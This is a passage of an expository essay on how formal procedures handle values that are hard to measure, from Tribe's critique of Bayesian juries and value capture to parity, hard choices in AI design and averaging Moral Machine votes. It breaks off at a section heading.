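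The hospital software meets only some of these conditions. A patient could understand the sentence "This score predicts the cost of your care" without seeing anything wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare many patients' scores with their medical records and race to show the harm. A patient who knows only her own score and illnesses cannot do that, however open the company is about its formula, so she needs someone with access to other patients' data to do it for her.

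In MedEthEx, the doctor decides whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous and enters the answer before the rule applies. A patient could therefore read all four of the rule's conditions and still miss the judgement that mattered most in his case. The man with the facial growth might accept every condition but deny that he was depressed, and he could object only if someone told him what the doctor had entered.

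## What happens to considerations that cannot be measured?

MedEthEx gave a score to every consideration it included, but many considerations never get one. A formal procedure can lose these in three ways. It can omit them, as MedEthEx omitted the unfairness of a drug's price. It can substitute something measurable, as the hospital software substituted the cost of care for need. It can also underweight them, which is harder to spot. For example, a hospital committee might receive a report that gives each patient's chance of survival as a percentage and explains in a paragraph how much one patient dreads dying away from home. Everyone reads the paragraph and nobody disputes it, but it counts for less in the decision than the members would say it should.

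### The palm print on the knife

The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe ran into all three losses in one worked example. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, was answering the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley, who wanted jurors to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife, and the knife carries a palm print like her boyfriend's. One person in a thousand has such a print. The theorem gives the probability that he is the killer as

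*P* × *a* / (*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*)

Here *P* is the probability of guilt a juror would have given before hearing about the print, *a* is the chance of finding such a print if the defendant is the killer, and *b* is the chance of finding it if he is not. Finkelstein and Fairley set *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.001. A juror who began 25% sure of guilt should therefore end up 99.7% sure.

Tribe objected that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, so *a* is less than 1. A worse problem is that *b* allows only for coincidence. The real killer could have planted the boyfriend's knife at the scene, so the print could be the boyfriend's even if he was innocent. If gloves and a frame-up each have a 10% chance, the calculated probability of guilt falls from 99.7% to 75%. Tribe summed up the habit of ignoring what is hard to quantify as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist," and guessed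 that two experts had overlooked the frame-up because it was awkward to fit into the formula.

In the same example, Finkelstein and Fairley called their result the probability of guilt, but it is the probability that the man used the knife to kill, and murder also requires intent. Evidence about identity is much easier to put into numbers than evidence about intent, so a jury using a formula may spend its time on identity.

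A judge could tell the jurors that frame-ups are possible and let them take that into account. They would then have to weigh 99.7% against an unquantified possibility, which is the difficulty the formula was supposed to remove. Tribe concluded that measuring some of the important variables and leaving the rest vague may produce more mistakes than measuring none.

In 1968, the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction in which the prosecutor had told the jury that a random couple had one chance in 12 million of sharing six features with the robbers, including a partly yellow car and a blond ponytail. The prosecutor had no evidence for the figures behind this calculation. The court also worried that the jurors, who had no number for the risk that the witnesses were lying or mistaken, would be tempted to give the prosecutor's number too much weight.

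### What a procedure expresses

Tribe also had an objection that would apply even if every variable had an accurate number. If jurors calculate that they are 95% sure of guilt and then convict, they are telling the defendant that they would rather accept a one in twenty chance of punishing an innocent man than ask for better evidence. Jurors today must have no reasonable doubt, and many would say they were certain, although everyone knows that some juries are wrong. Tribe thought that a community shows an accused person more respect by tolerating unavoidable mistakes than by setting an acceptable rate of error and aiming for it. The presumption of innocence has a similar purpose, since it commits the community to treating the accused as innocent until it has heard him, whatever jurors privately suspect about how many defendants are guilty. A juror who has to write down a probability of guilt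 before the defence has spoken can hardly keep that commitment.

An economist might suggest giving respect for the accused its own weight in the total. Tribe replied that such a calculation assumes a community's values are fixed and looks for the rule that best serves them, but the choice of rule can change them. If a country abolished the right to silence on the basis of such a calculation, it might come to care less about the dignity that the right protected, and the weights would then be out of date.

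Accepting this argument would make decisions harder to contest. It is hard to challenge a court system for convicting too many innocent people if it never states how many it expects to convict. Tribe granted that if juries did convict despite a measured doubt, admitting it could create pressure for reform, but denied that they do. However, Tribe offered no evidence about what jurors think, and even if they do feel certain, that makes an innocent defendant no safer than if they knew the odds.

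Tribe limited the point about measured doubt to criminal trials, and perhaps to serious ones, where a verdict assigns blame. Ranking patients for kidneys does not involve blame, though Clive Grawe still saw the life-years plan as a punishment for having stayed healthy. In a later lecture, *Seven Deadly Sins of Straining the Constitution Through a Pseudo-Scientific Sieve*, Tribe (1984) accused the US Supreme Court of similar faults when it used cost-benefit analysis. These included neglecting intangible effects, overlooking how differently a rule can affect rich and poor, and giving up responsibility for the choice.

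### Numbers beside words

Tribe's evidence for underweighting was only one court's worry and an oversight by two authors. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) reports much better evidence from 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which respect appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or bars.

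In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. The five-star hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people when ratings were shown as numbers and prices as rows of dollar signs, compared with 33.0% when prices were shown as numbers and ratings as rows of stars. Participants knew the range of prices and ratings, so they could work out that each dollar sign stood for $100.

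That result does not show which group's choices were distorted. In another experiment, researchers asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). Where these chances were described in words, the researchers told participants what percentage each description meant, for instance that "almost certain" meant 95%.

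| What appeared as a number | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. People's preference was fairly stable when both facts came in the same form, but shifted in one direction or the other when only one was a number. This supports Tribe's suspicion of partial measurement. It also suggests that a committee could avoid the distortion by either measuring everything or putting everything into words. But both likelihoods in the experiment had exact numbers and agreed verbal equivalents, and the chance of a frame-up has neither.

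Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", how easily people can use information to judge differences. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but harder to judge the gap between "almost certain" and "a very good chance". To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were written as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park if benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did if efficiency was. When the researchers wrote the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the attribute given as a number no longer had an advantage.

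Expertise may not protect people from the effect. In a representative sample of 602 American adults, each of whom decided which of two charities would receive a real dollar, the effect was stronger among those who felt comfortable with numbers, while measured skill with numbers made no detectable difference. People may also not notice the effect in themselves. In an experiment about restaurants, participants were about equally likely to call cost more important than travel time whether cost or travel time was given as a number. A committee chair who asked members to state their priorities would therefore probably not discover that they were underweighting something.

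It is less clear how far this applies to moral choices. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, with two options and two attributes, and the participants decided alone, so nobody could point out that they were neglecting half the information. Chang and colleagues also think the effect might vanish or reverse where people find it distasteful to attach a number to something, such as in moral trade-offs. A doctor who would hate to score a patient's dread of dying away from home might give it extra weight for that reason. Finding out which tendency is stronger would take an experiment with real committees.

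### Who builds the common unit

All these experiments began after someone had produced the scores. Sociologists have studied how that happens. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) define commensuration as comparing different things according to a common metric, and analyse it as a form of power. They examine what people do when they put things on a common scale, and what is at stake when someone refuses. Whether values can really share a scale is a separate, philosophical question.

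Wendy Espeland's main case is Orme Dam. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, she recounts that the US Bureau of Reclamation planned for more than 40 years to build it where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The reservoir would have flooded much of the reservation of the Fort McDowell Yavapai. The bureau's older engineers were loyal to the dam and its political backers. Newer staff wanted to compare the alternatives on common measures and believed that this would make the bureau more democratic. Their approach included the effects on local people in the analysis.

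The Yavapai regarded the land as part of who they were, and objected to comparing it with flood control and water supply at all, however highly it was valued. The newer planners had corrected an omission by including the land in their analysis, but from the Yavapai's point of view they had replaced it with something that a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh. The government dropped Orme Dam in 1981, and the comparison of alternatives may well have helped the Yavapai even though they rejected its terms. Espeland found that they came out of the struggle with a stronger sense of their own history and power.

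American law schools had less success resisting a common measure. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland points out that the magazine *US News and World Report* ranks every school by the same formula, including those whose mission was public service. Hauser (2016) observes in *Comparable metrics* that standard measures allow comparison but necessarily lose information. The deans could explain what the formula missed at their own schools, but their early attempts to resist failed because applicants were choosing schools by rank, and those choices fed back into the rankings. A dean who won the argument about the formula could still have to run the school to suit it. The magazine could not have freed the deans simply by admitting that they were right, because much of the formula's authority came from the thousands of applicants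 who relied on it.

### When a metric becomes the goal

Some of those applicants seem to have stopped asking what they wanted from a law school. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses them as an example in *Value Capture* (2024). In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich or still forming, and an institution offers a simple, explicit version of them, often a number. That version comes to dominate their reasoning, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. Nguyen also describes a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, and who refused to go to the opera on a European holiday because it involved too little walking.

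Value capture happens when a number replaces someone's own idea of what matters, rather than just guiding her. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily number of steps, ask after a few months whether she does feel healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't. She is still judging the target by her own idea of health. An academic who says she cares about truth, but judges each of her articles by its citation count, has let the number replace her own standard, and she could easily miss the change. The same can happen to groups. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became intent on raising their rank, although no reward depended on it.

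Nguyen argues that value capture is harmful because the adopted values fit the person poorly. People find out which goals suit them partly by living with them and noticing whether they are absorbed or miserable. Nguyen took up rock climbing and tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, but became exhausted and filled with dread. Climbing became a pleasure again when Nguyen aimed to move gracefully instead. An institution's metric has to mean the same thing for everyone, so people who adopt it cannot adjust it to suit themselves. Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong. Everybody gets values from other people, and many people buy a Fitbit hoping it will take over, because they have failed to exercise without it.

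It is hard to judge how common value capture is. A student who picks the highest-ranked school may have absorbed the ranking as a value, or may just know that employers look at it. Where value capture does occur, it makes a substitution much harder to challenge. Doctors who remember what they meant by "need" can object that a cost score does not measure it. If they come to use "high need" to mean a high score, the people best placed to object will no longer see a reason to.

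### Value judgements inside the measure

Many measurements already depend on value judgements, so contrasting hard numbers with soft values can mislead. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it with a survey, but someone must first decide whether well-being means feeling cheerful, being satisfied with one's life or having what a person needs. A person can have one of these without the others. For example, a woman who has learned to expect very little may report that she is satisfied with her life while she lacks decent housing and medical care.

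Researchers could remove the value judgement and report only that commuters give lower answers to a certain question. Alexandrova thinks this would discard what made the research worth doing, since a council deciding where to build houses wants to know whether people's lives will go better. She would keep mixed claims but have researchers identify the value judgements in them, check whether people disagree about those judgements, and consult the people concerned if they do. Measured considerations would then face the same scrutiny as unmeasured ones. A committee that knows its well-being score depends on a disputed idea of a good life has less reason to favour the score over the paragraph beside it. However, when consulted, the woman who expects little may endorse the measure that makes her look well off.

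### What more measurement can repair

Defenders of measurement reply that leaving something unmeasured does not protect it. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes an American committee that proposed in 1934 to put figures on the "intangible factors" in water projects, so that the comparison would cover social as well as private gains and losses. Damage to homes and better opportunities for recreation would count alongside irrigation and power. Leaving such effects out of a total in practice values them at zero. Measuring them corrects that, but a lost home then has to enter the total as a sum of money, perhaps its market price or the tax it no longer yields, and neither covers what the home meant to the family. The figure may be treated as the whole loss, so the people who choose it need to hear from the family.

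Counting has also helped groups that were easy to ignore. The foreword *What Numbers Do* notes that inclusion in a national census can give people a sense of belonging and power, and that the estimate that 10% of Americans were gay shaped the gay rights movement. Surveys in the 1990s found much lower shares, so the figure's influence did not depend on its accuracy. Researchers found the racial disparity in the hospital software only because they could count illnesses among Black and White patients. Counting can bring overlooked people into consideration, but it does less to include their reasons, since a headcount does not show what a group wants. Nor does being counted protect people. The same foreword recalls the numbers that the Nazis tattooed on Jewish prisoners.

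A third reply is that analysts can often do without an exact figure. Break-even analysis asks how large an unmeasured value would have to be to change the decision. The White House budget office recommended it to American regulators in 2003, and the US Department of Justice used it in 2010 for rules that required more space around toilets in public buildings. The benefits the department could price were less than the construction cost, but it could not price sparing wheelchair users humiliation or dependence on a helper. It worked out how much these benefits would have to be worth to them per visit to make up the difference, and judged the amount very small. If the shortfall were $4 million a year and people made 8 million visits, the question would be whether dignity and independence were worth 50 cents a visit, which most people can answer without knowing their exact value.

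The method also works on Tribe's murder case. Suppose a juror would convict at 95%. With Finkelstein and Fairley's other figures, the calculated probability of guilt falls below 95% once the chance that someone framed an innocent boyfriend exceeds about 1 in 60. A 10% chance of gloves, on its own, leaves it at 99.7%. The jurors could therefore stop arguing about gloves and ask whether anyone had a motive to frame him and access to his knife. Tribe conceded something close to this. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa read Tribe's argument and remarked that it showed how well mathematics can reveal the source and size of such distortions. Tribe agreed, and said his objection was to the formal use of mathematics at trial.

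Of the three replies, break-even analysis does the most to counter underweighting, because it gives people a definite number to compare with their vague worry. Chang and colleagues found steadier preferences when both sides of a choice had the same form, though they did not test break-even questions. The method is much less decisive when the threshold falls in the range where reasonable people disagree, or when several unmeasured values favour different choices. It cannot help with a consideration nobody has thought of. For example, Finkelstein and Fairley would not have calculated a threshold for a frame-up that had not occurred to them.

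It also does not answer Tribe's objection about respect. The calculation needs the juror's 95%, and Tribe thought a criminal court should not announce a tolerance for error like that. Similarly, the Bureau of Reclamation could have worked out how much the Yavapai's land would need to be worth to rule out the dam, without asking them to name a price, but they would still have objected to the comparison.

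## Can competing values be put on one scale?

People can choose between two things without having a unit that measures both, and without thinking the one they choose is better. The Yavapai could have given this reply to a planner who told them it was pointless to refuse to compare the reservation with the reservoir, because somebody had to choose between them and would rank one above the other by choosing.

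Two values are incommensurable, as the term is used here, when no common unit measures them. Choices between such values are often easy. A patient's life clearly matters more than a convenient parking space, though no unit measures both. Two options are incomparable when no value relation holds between them, not even equality. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to any pair of options in which neither is better and the two are not equal.

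Most formal models also assume trichotomy, the principle that if two options are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. This holds for lengths and weights, but Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford (not the Chang of the hotel experiments), denies that it holds for values.

### A tie that a tenth of a point breaks

Suppose a health board can afford either a dialysis clinic or a hospice. It scores each out of ten, first for lengthening lives and then for easing suffering. The clinic gets (8, 3) and the hospice gets (3, 8). With equal weights both total 11, so a program would report a tie. If the clinic then gains room for one more dialysis machine, its score rises to (8.1, 3) and the program recommends it by 11.1 to 11.

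Board members who had been torn between the two might welcome the extra machine and still be torn. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, builds the small-improvement argument on judgements like theirs:

1. The original clinic is neither better nor worse than the hospice.
2. The improved clinic is better than the original clinic.
3. The improved clinic is not better than the hospice.
4. If the original clinic and the hospice were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.

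The original clinic is neither better than the hospice, nor worse, nor equally good. The program could not reproduce this with different weights. If lengthening lives has weight *w* and easing suffering has weight 1 − *w*, the original clinic scores 3 + 5*w* and the hospice scores 8 − 5*w*. They tie only when *w* is exactly 0.5, and any improvement to either one then breaks the tie. The same is true of every method that gives each option a single number, because raising one of two equal scores makes it higher than the other.

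Chang calls the missing relation parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but favours neither option. It typically arises when options are very different in kind but roughly as good overall. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one original but badly developed, the other solid but unoriginal.

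Two options that are each on a par with a third may not be on a par with each other. The improved clinic and the original clinic are both on a par with the hospice, but the improved clinic is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity considerably harder for robots to handle than betterness or equality. A program that has found each clinic on a par with the hospice cannot infer from this how the clinics compare with each other.

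### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

The argument depends on step 3, and a critic can object that one service really is better and the board just can't tell which. Chang replies with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You have tried both and prefer neither, and adding cream to the pie doesn't settle the choice, even though you have all the relevant information. This reply works for taste, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. But a board has no such authority over the worth of a hospice, and Chang only extrapolates from the first case to the second. Some of the board's difficulty may well be ignorance.

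The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation in the chapter *Incommensurateness is vagueness*. Someone may find neither of two colours redder, though they don't seem equally red. Broome argues that such cases show only that comparative words are vague. "Better" would then be like "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs does not resolve. There would be several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and the clinic would be better on some and the hospice on others. An earlier version of Broome's case relied on a "collapsing principle", but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to it, and Broome calls neither of the chapter's two arguments conclusive. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view without that principle. The view has the advantage of economy, since everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

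Another possibility is that the two services are incomparable. Chang argues against incomparability by imagining a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. But the same style of reasoning proves that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being one. Chang's better argument is that people choose careers and places to live for reasons, which would be hard to explain if the options could not be compared.

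### Why Chang rejects the coin

The four explanations suggest different things for the board to do next.

| Why the choice is hard | What the board might do | Would Chang allow a coin flip? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: one service is better, but nobody knows which | Find out more | Yes |
| Vagueness: "better" has no settled meaning here | Make the standard more precise | Yes |
| Incomparability: the services stand in no relation of value | Choose without guidance from reasons | Yes |
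| Parity: they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Commit to one | No |

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, says that a coin flip is never "intrinsically" permissible in a hard choice, meaning that nothing about how the options relate would justify it. A shortage of time might still justify it. If two options are equal, it makes no difference which one a person gets, so a coin is as good a method as any. But options on a par differ in ways that matter, and a coin ignores those differences.

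A person can instead commit to one of the options. In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes reasons the world gives us from reasons we create by an act of will. When the given reasons favour neither a career in law nor one in philosophy, someone can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This gives her a new reason to choose philosophy, which may then be the better career for her. Chang thinks this is partly how people make themselves who they are.

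The ban on coins is harder to defend than the account of commitment. Chang also allows people to "drift", which means choosing an option intentionally without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please their parents. If drifting into law is rational, it is not obvious why choosing law by coin toss would be irrational. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks a coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but not for graver decisions. Someone who holds the vagueness view need not treat grave decisions casually either. The age at which childhood ends is vague, for example, but legislators don't set the voting age by tossing a coin.

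### Two charges against AI design

In a February 2025 lecture in Oxford, Chang argued that AI designers make two mistakes about human values. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the first is to assume that a machine can achieve an evaluative goal across a wide range of circumstances by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy. For example, an employer wants the best candidate, and the software looks for CVs like those of current staff. Chang proposes that machines instead process evaluative facts directly, in small systems that each cover one kind of normative problem.

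Using a cost score as a proxy for medical need is a good example of this mistake. Chang's remedy is less convincing, because a machine can only receive an evaluative fact as somebody's recorded judgement. MedEthEx already worked that way, and its ethicists' ratings hid the most important disagreements.

The second mistake is trichotomy, the assumption that one of two options must be better or the two must be equal. A standard system comparing two candidates therefore picks one or declares a tie. Designers usually set weights and adjust them until the results seem acceptable. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) traces the assumption to the objective function, the formula that turns a model's results into a single number, which training then raises or lowers. Goodman argues that some definitions of fairness are on a par (comparable, but neither better,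 worse nor equal), so people have to commit to one before a system can apply it, and concludes that there are choices AI should not resolve.

Chang would rather redesign the machine. Her Parity Framework gives a system a fourth possible output, "the choice is hard". When the system reaches that result, it stops and refers the choice to people. In the recruitment example on the Oxford Faculty of Law's page *The Parity Model*, a hiring committee discusses which values matter most for the post, and its commitment settles the case and changes how the algorithm ranks later candidates. Chang thinks that even a correct prediction of the committee's commitment cannot replace it, because only an actual commitment creates a new reason for the choice. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it cannot yet show whether the method works in a real hiring department.

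In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), a student interviewer suggested that ordinary systems would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compared these systems to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

Wang also questions the proposal because ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and few have complained. Wang adds that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice back to its passenger, and that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means. A language model will readily describe a choice as hard if asked, but Wang doubts that this is more than a prediction of what people would say.

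### Partial orders and Pareto sets

Mathematicians have long used partial orders, which rank some pairs of options and leave others unranked. One example is dominance, where one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every option that no other option dominates.

Suppose the board is considering the original clinic (8, 3), an improved clinic (8.1, 3), a full hospice (3, 8) and a smaller hospice (3, 7). The improved clinic dominates the original and the full hospice dominates the smaller one, so the Pareto set contains the improved clinic and the full hospice. Neither clinic dominates the full hospice or is dominated by it. Existing mathematics can therefore represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other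 from choosing one that no other option beats. The board can use the second rule even when its ranking has gaps.

But dominance leaves too many pairs unranked. Suppose a clinic scores (9, 3) and a hospital garden scores (1, 3.1). Neither dominates the other, because the garden is a tenth of a point better at easing suffering, yet no board would find the choice hard. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which are both Pareto optimal if cake counts for anything. A Pareto set can also contain options that someone regards as exactly equal, such as three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. So the fact that two options are both in the set doesn't show that choosing between them is hard.

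Dominance also needs a score on each criterion, so it assumes trichotomy again within each one. One hospice might ease suffering by relieving pain and another by relieving fear, and the two could be on a par in that respect. If the board has to score both at 8, it treats them as equal, and the difference between them is lost before the overall comparison. Chang notes that if parity is possible, an option can be better than another in one respect and on a par with it in every other, yet not be better overall.

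A partial order can represent a hard choice by leaving two options unranked, but it does not explain why they are unranked. Chang accepts that some sophisticated systems already allow for incompleteness, but says that hard choices are something else. They differ in what the missing ranking means and what people should do about it. The mathematics cannot settle either question, so a designer has to specify both.

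### Wang's two problems

Wang argues that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot identify hard choices, a limitation called the Identification Problem. If they add up weighted scores, they always find a winner or a tie. If they compute a Pareto set, they cannot separate the hard choices in it from the easy ones.

This matters even if everyone agrees about ethics. Experts might be certain that efficiency and fairness both count and that no exact ratio between them is correct, so an agent with exact weights would misrepresent what they all believe. People may also distrust an adviser who never finds a decision difficult. An agent that learns from people's choices will misread some of those choices. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over, and the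 booking looks the same in all three cases.

Wang proposes giving the agent several sets of weights, each representing a permissible view of how much the objectives matter. If every set favours the same option, the agent prefers it. If the sets favour different options, the agent reports a hard choice. The idea comes from a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each have a reasonable ranking.

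The health board could use two such jurors, one giving lengthening lives a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55. The first scores the original clinic at 5.25 and the hospice at 5.75, and the second reverses those figures. They still disagree when the clinic's score for lengthening lives rises to 8.1, and they agree on the clinic only when that score passes about 9.1, so the choice stays hard until the improvement is large. Both also prefer the clinic at (9, 3) to the garden, although dominance could not rank those two options.

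Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it. Its obvious weak point is that somebody must decide that 0.45 is a permissible weight and 0.44 is not. The calculation is also the same however the disagreement is interpreted. Broome could treat the two weights as two ways of making "better" precise, while someone who attributes the disagreement to ignorance could treat them as guesses at an unknown correct weight. People with different interpretations could run the same program and still disagree about whether the board should do more research, define its terms or commit.

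Even an agent that identified hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice means deliberating until one forms a preference, as a student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to do when torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. People do this partly by revising what they want. Wang holds that AI agents cannot yet revise their aims in this way, because systems that modify their own goals do so under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. An agent that could revise its aims as people do might be more accountable for its choices than one that picked at random, but it would be harder to understand and to keep to human goals. Wang does not decide whether anyone should build one.

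### The money pump

The best-known argument for complete rankings is that anyone without one can lose money for nothing. Suppose the board has plans for the improved clinic. The hospice is not worse, so the board may swap to it. The original clinic is not worse than the hospice, so the board may swap again. It now has a worse plan than the one it began with, and it would reasonably pay £1,000 to put the extra machine back. That returns it to its first plan, £1,000 poorer, and the same swaps could happen again. A board with a complete and consistent ranking would refuse one of the first two swaps, because if the hospice is at least as good as the improved clinic, it must be better than the original.

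This shows only that an incomplete ranking permits the losing sequence. Chang answers that once a board has committed to the clinic, it has a reason to stay with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome thinks that choosing law over music also decides against any lesser career in music, so the person has already ruled out a later offer of one unless they repudiate the first choice. A programmer could get a similar result by forbidding the system to accept anything worse than an option it has given up.

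These answers work, but they make decisions depend on earlier choices. Two boards with identical proposals could get different recommendations because one board had given something up the year before. Anyone who wanted to challenge the recommendation would need the record of those choices as well as the scores.

### Whose choice is it?

Chang developed her theory for a single person or authority, but a hospice serves a whole district. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, apply parity to settings where many stakeholders have different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what it means for a system to be safe, and that developers need channels through which the people affected can help set the criteria. These channels should cover which features of the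 world the system represents, what it optimises, and how people oversee it once it is running. Those decisions correspond closely to the vocabulary, weights and authority that a challenger might want to dispute.

Extending parity to groups can make ordinary disagreement look like a hard choice. A kidney specialist may be sure that the clinic is better, and a palliative nurse equally sure that the hospice is. Neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. The board's difficulty is that they disagree, and telling them that the options are on a par would misdescribe what each believes. Dobbe and colleagues are still right that someone's ranking will prevail, and that a formula can hide whose ranking it was.

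A forced ranking hides the value judgement behind the weights. A report that gives the scores as "clinic 11.1, hospice 11.0" looks like a finding, and a board member who objects seems to be disputing the arithmetic. If the report instead states that the clinic wins when lengthening lives gets more than about half the weight, and the hospice wins otherwise, the board can see that it has to argue about how much weight lengthening lives should get. Self-driving cars also hide value judgements in weights, on a large scale. Their planning software adds weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress, and engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. Wang remarks that "no one claims that the resulting weights represent a defensible ethical judgment", although the weights help to determine how the car distributes risk among the people on the road.

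Some decisions need a complete ranking. When a donated liver arrives, one patient has to come first. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing livers across the United States. Each policy would rank every patient. But the researchers compared the policies themselves on total deaths, regional inequality and the distance organs travelled, and discarded those that others dominated. They left the policy community to choose among the rest, so the trade-off between saving more lives and treating regions equally stayed open to argument.

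A gap in a ranking can also give officials unexamined discretion, as when staff skipped patients on the kidney list. Commitment makes this risk worse because, if the given reasons really have run out, a board that commits to the hospice has no further argument to offer a family that wanted the clinic. The family could still challenge the range of weights that made the choice look close, or ask why the board was entitled to commit on the district's behalf.

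## Can the average of many people's judgements stand in for deliberation?

A health board that wanted a mandate for choosing the hospice could survey the district's residents, fit a model to their answers and let the model rank later proposals. GenEth learned from cases that an ethicist had judged, whereas a survey needs no ethicists and can include millions of people. Researchers have tried this with judgements about self-driving cars, kidney patients and everyday conduct.

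### How 1.3 million people voted on a car crash

In June 2016 researchers at MIT opened a website called Moral Machine, which showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and had them choose who would die. In one dilemma, the car could hit three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their age and their social status. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

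Awad and colleagues offered these results as information for policymakers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that decides. It describes each outcome by 23 features, including how many girls, male athletes or dogs are affected. For each voter, the program looks for a weight for every feature. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the chance that the voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z is

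P(X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Here Φ is a standard statistical function that turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely. It then averages each weight across all voters. In an emergency, the car would take the option with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this for cases where the car could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

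The models are averaged in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run a million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, if the averaged model represents society's preferences, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under all the common voting rules. Designers therefore don't have to argue about which rule to use. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the same sequence of learning, summarising and voting.

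However, averaging voters' weights can reverse the result of a majority vote. Suppose two voters' models score saving two adults 1 point above saving a child, while a third voter's model scores saving the child 3 points higher. A majority vote favours the adults by two to one, but the average favours the child by a third of a point. In this model, a large difference in scores means that a voter chooses predictably. The third voter may have deep convictions about children, or may have clicked on the child every time just to finish the game.

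Such conflicts seem to be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with simulated votes among the individual models, and found that they agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. The averaged model therefore summarises the individual models accurately. It is less clear how accurately the individual models represent people's judgements, because each person had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 choices.

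A worldwide average may also match nobody's actual views. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in one that included most of Latin America. Visitors to the site also showed a weaker but clear preference for sparing executives over homeless people. A designer could, and probably should, delete social status from the list of features, but would then overrule the voters on moral grounds. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already done something similar in 2017, when it rejected any distinction based on personal features, including age.

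### The same kidney question, ten times

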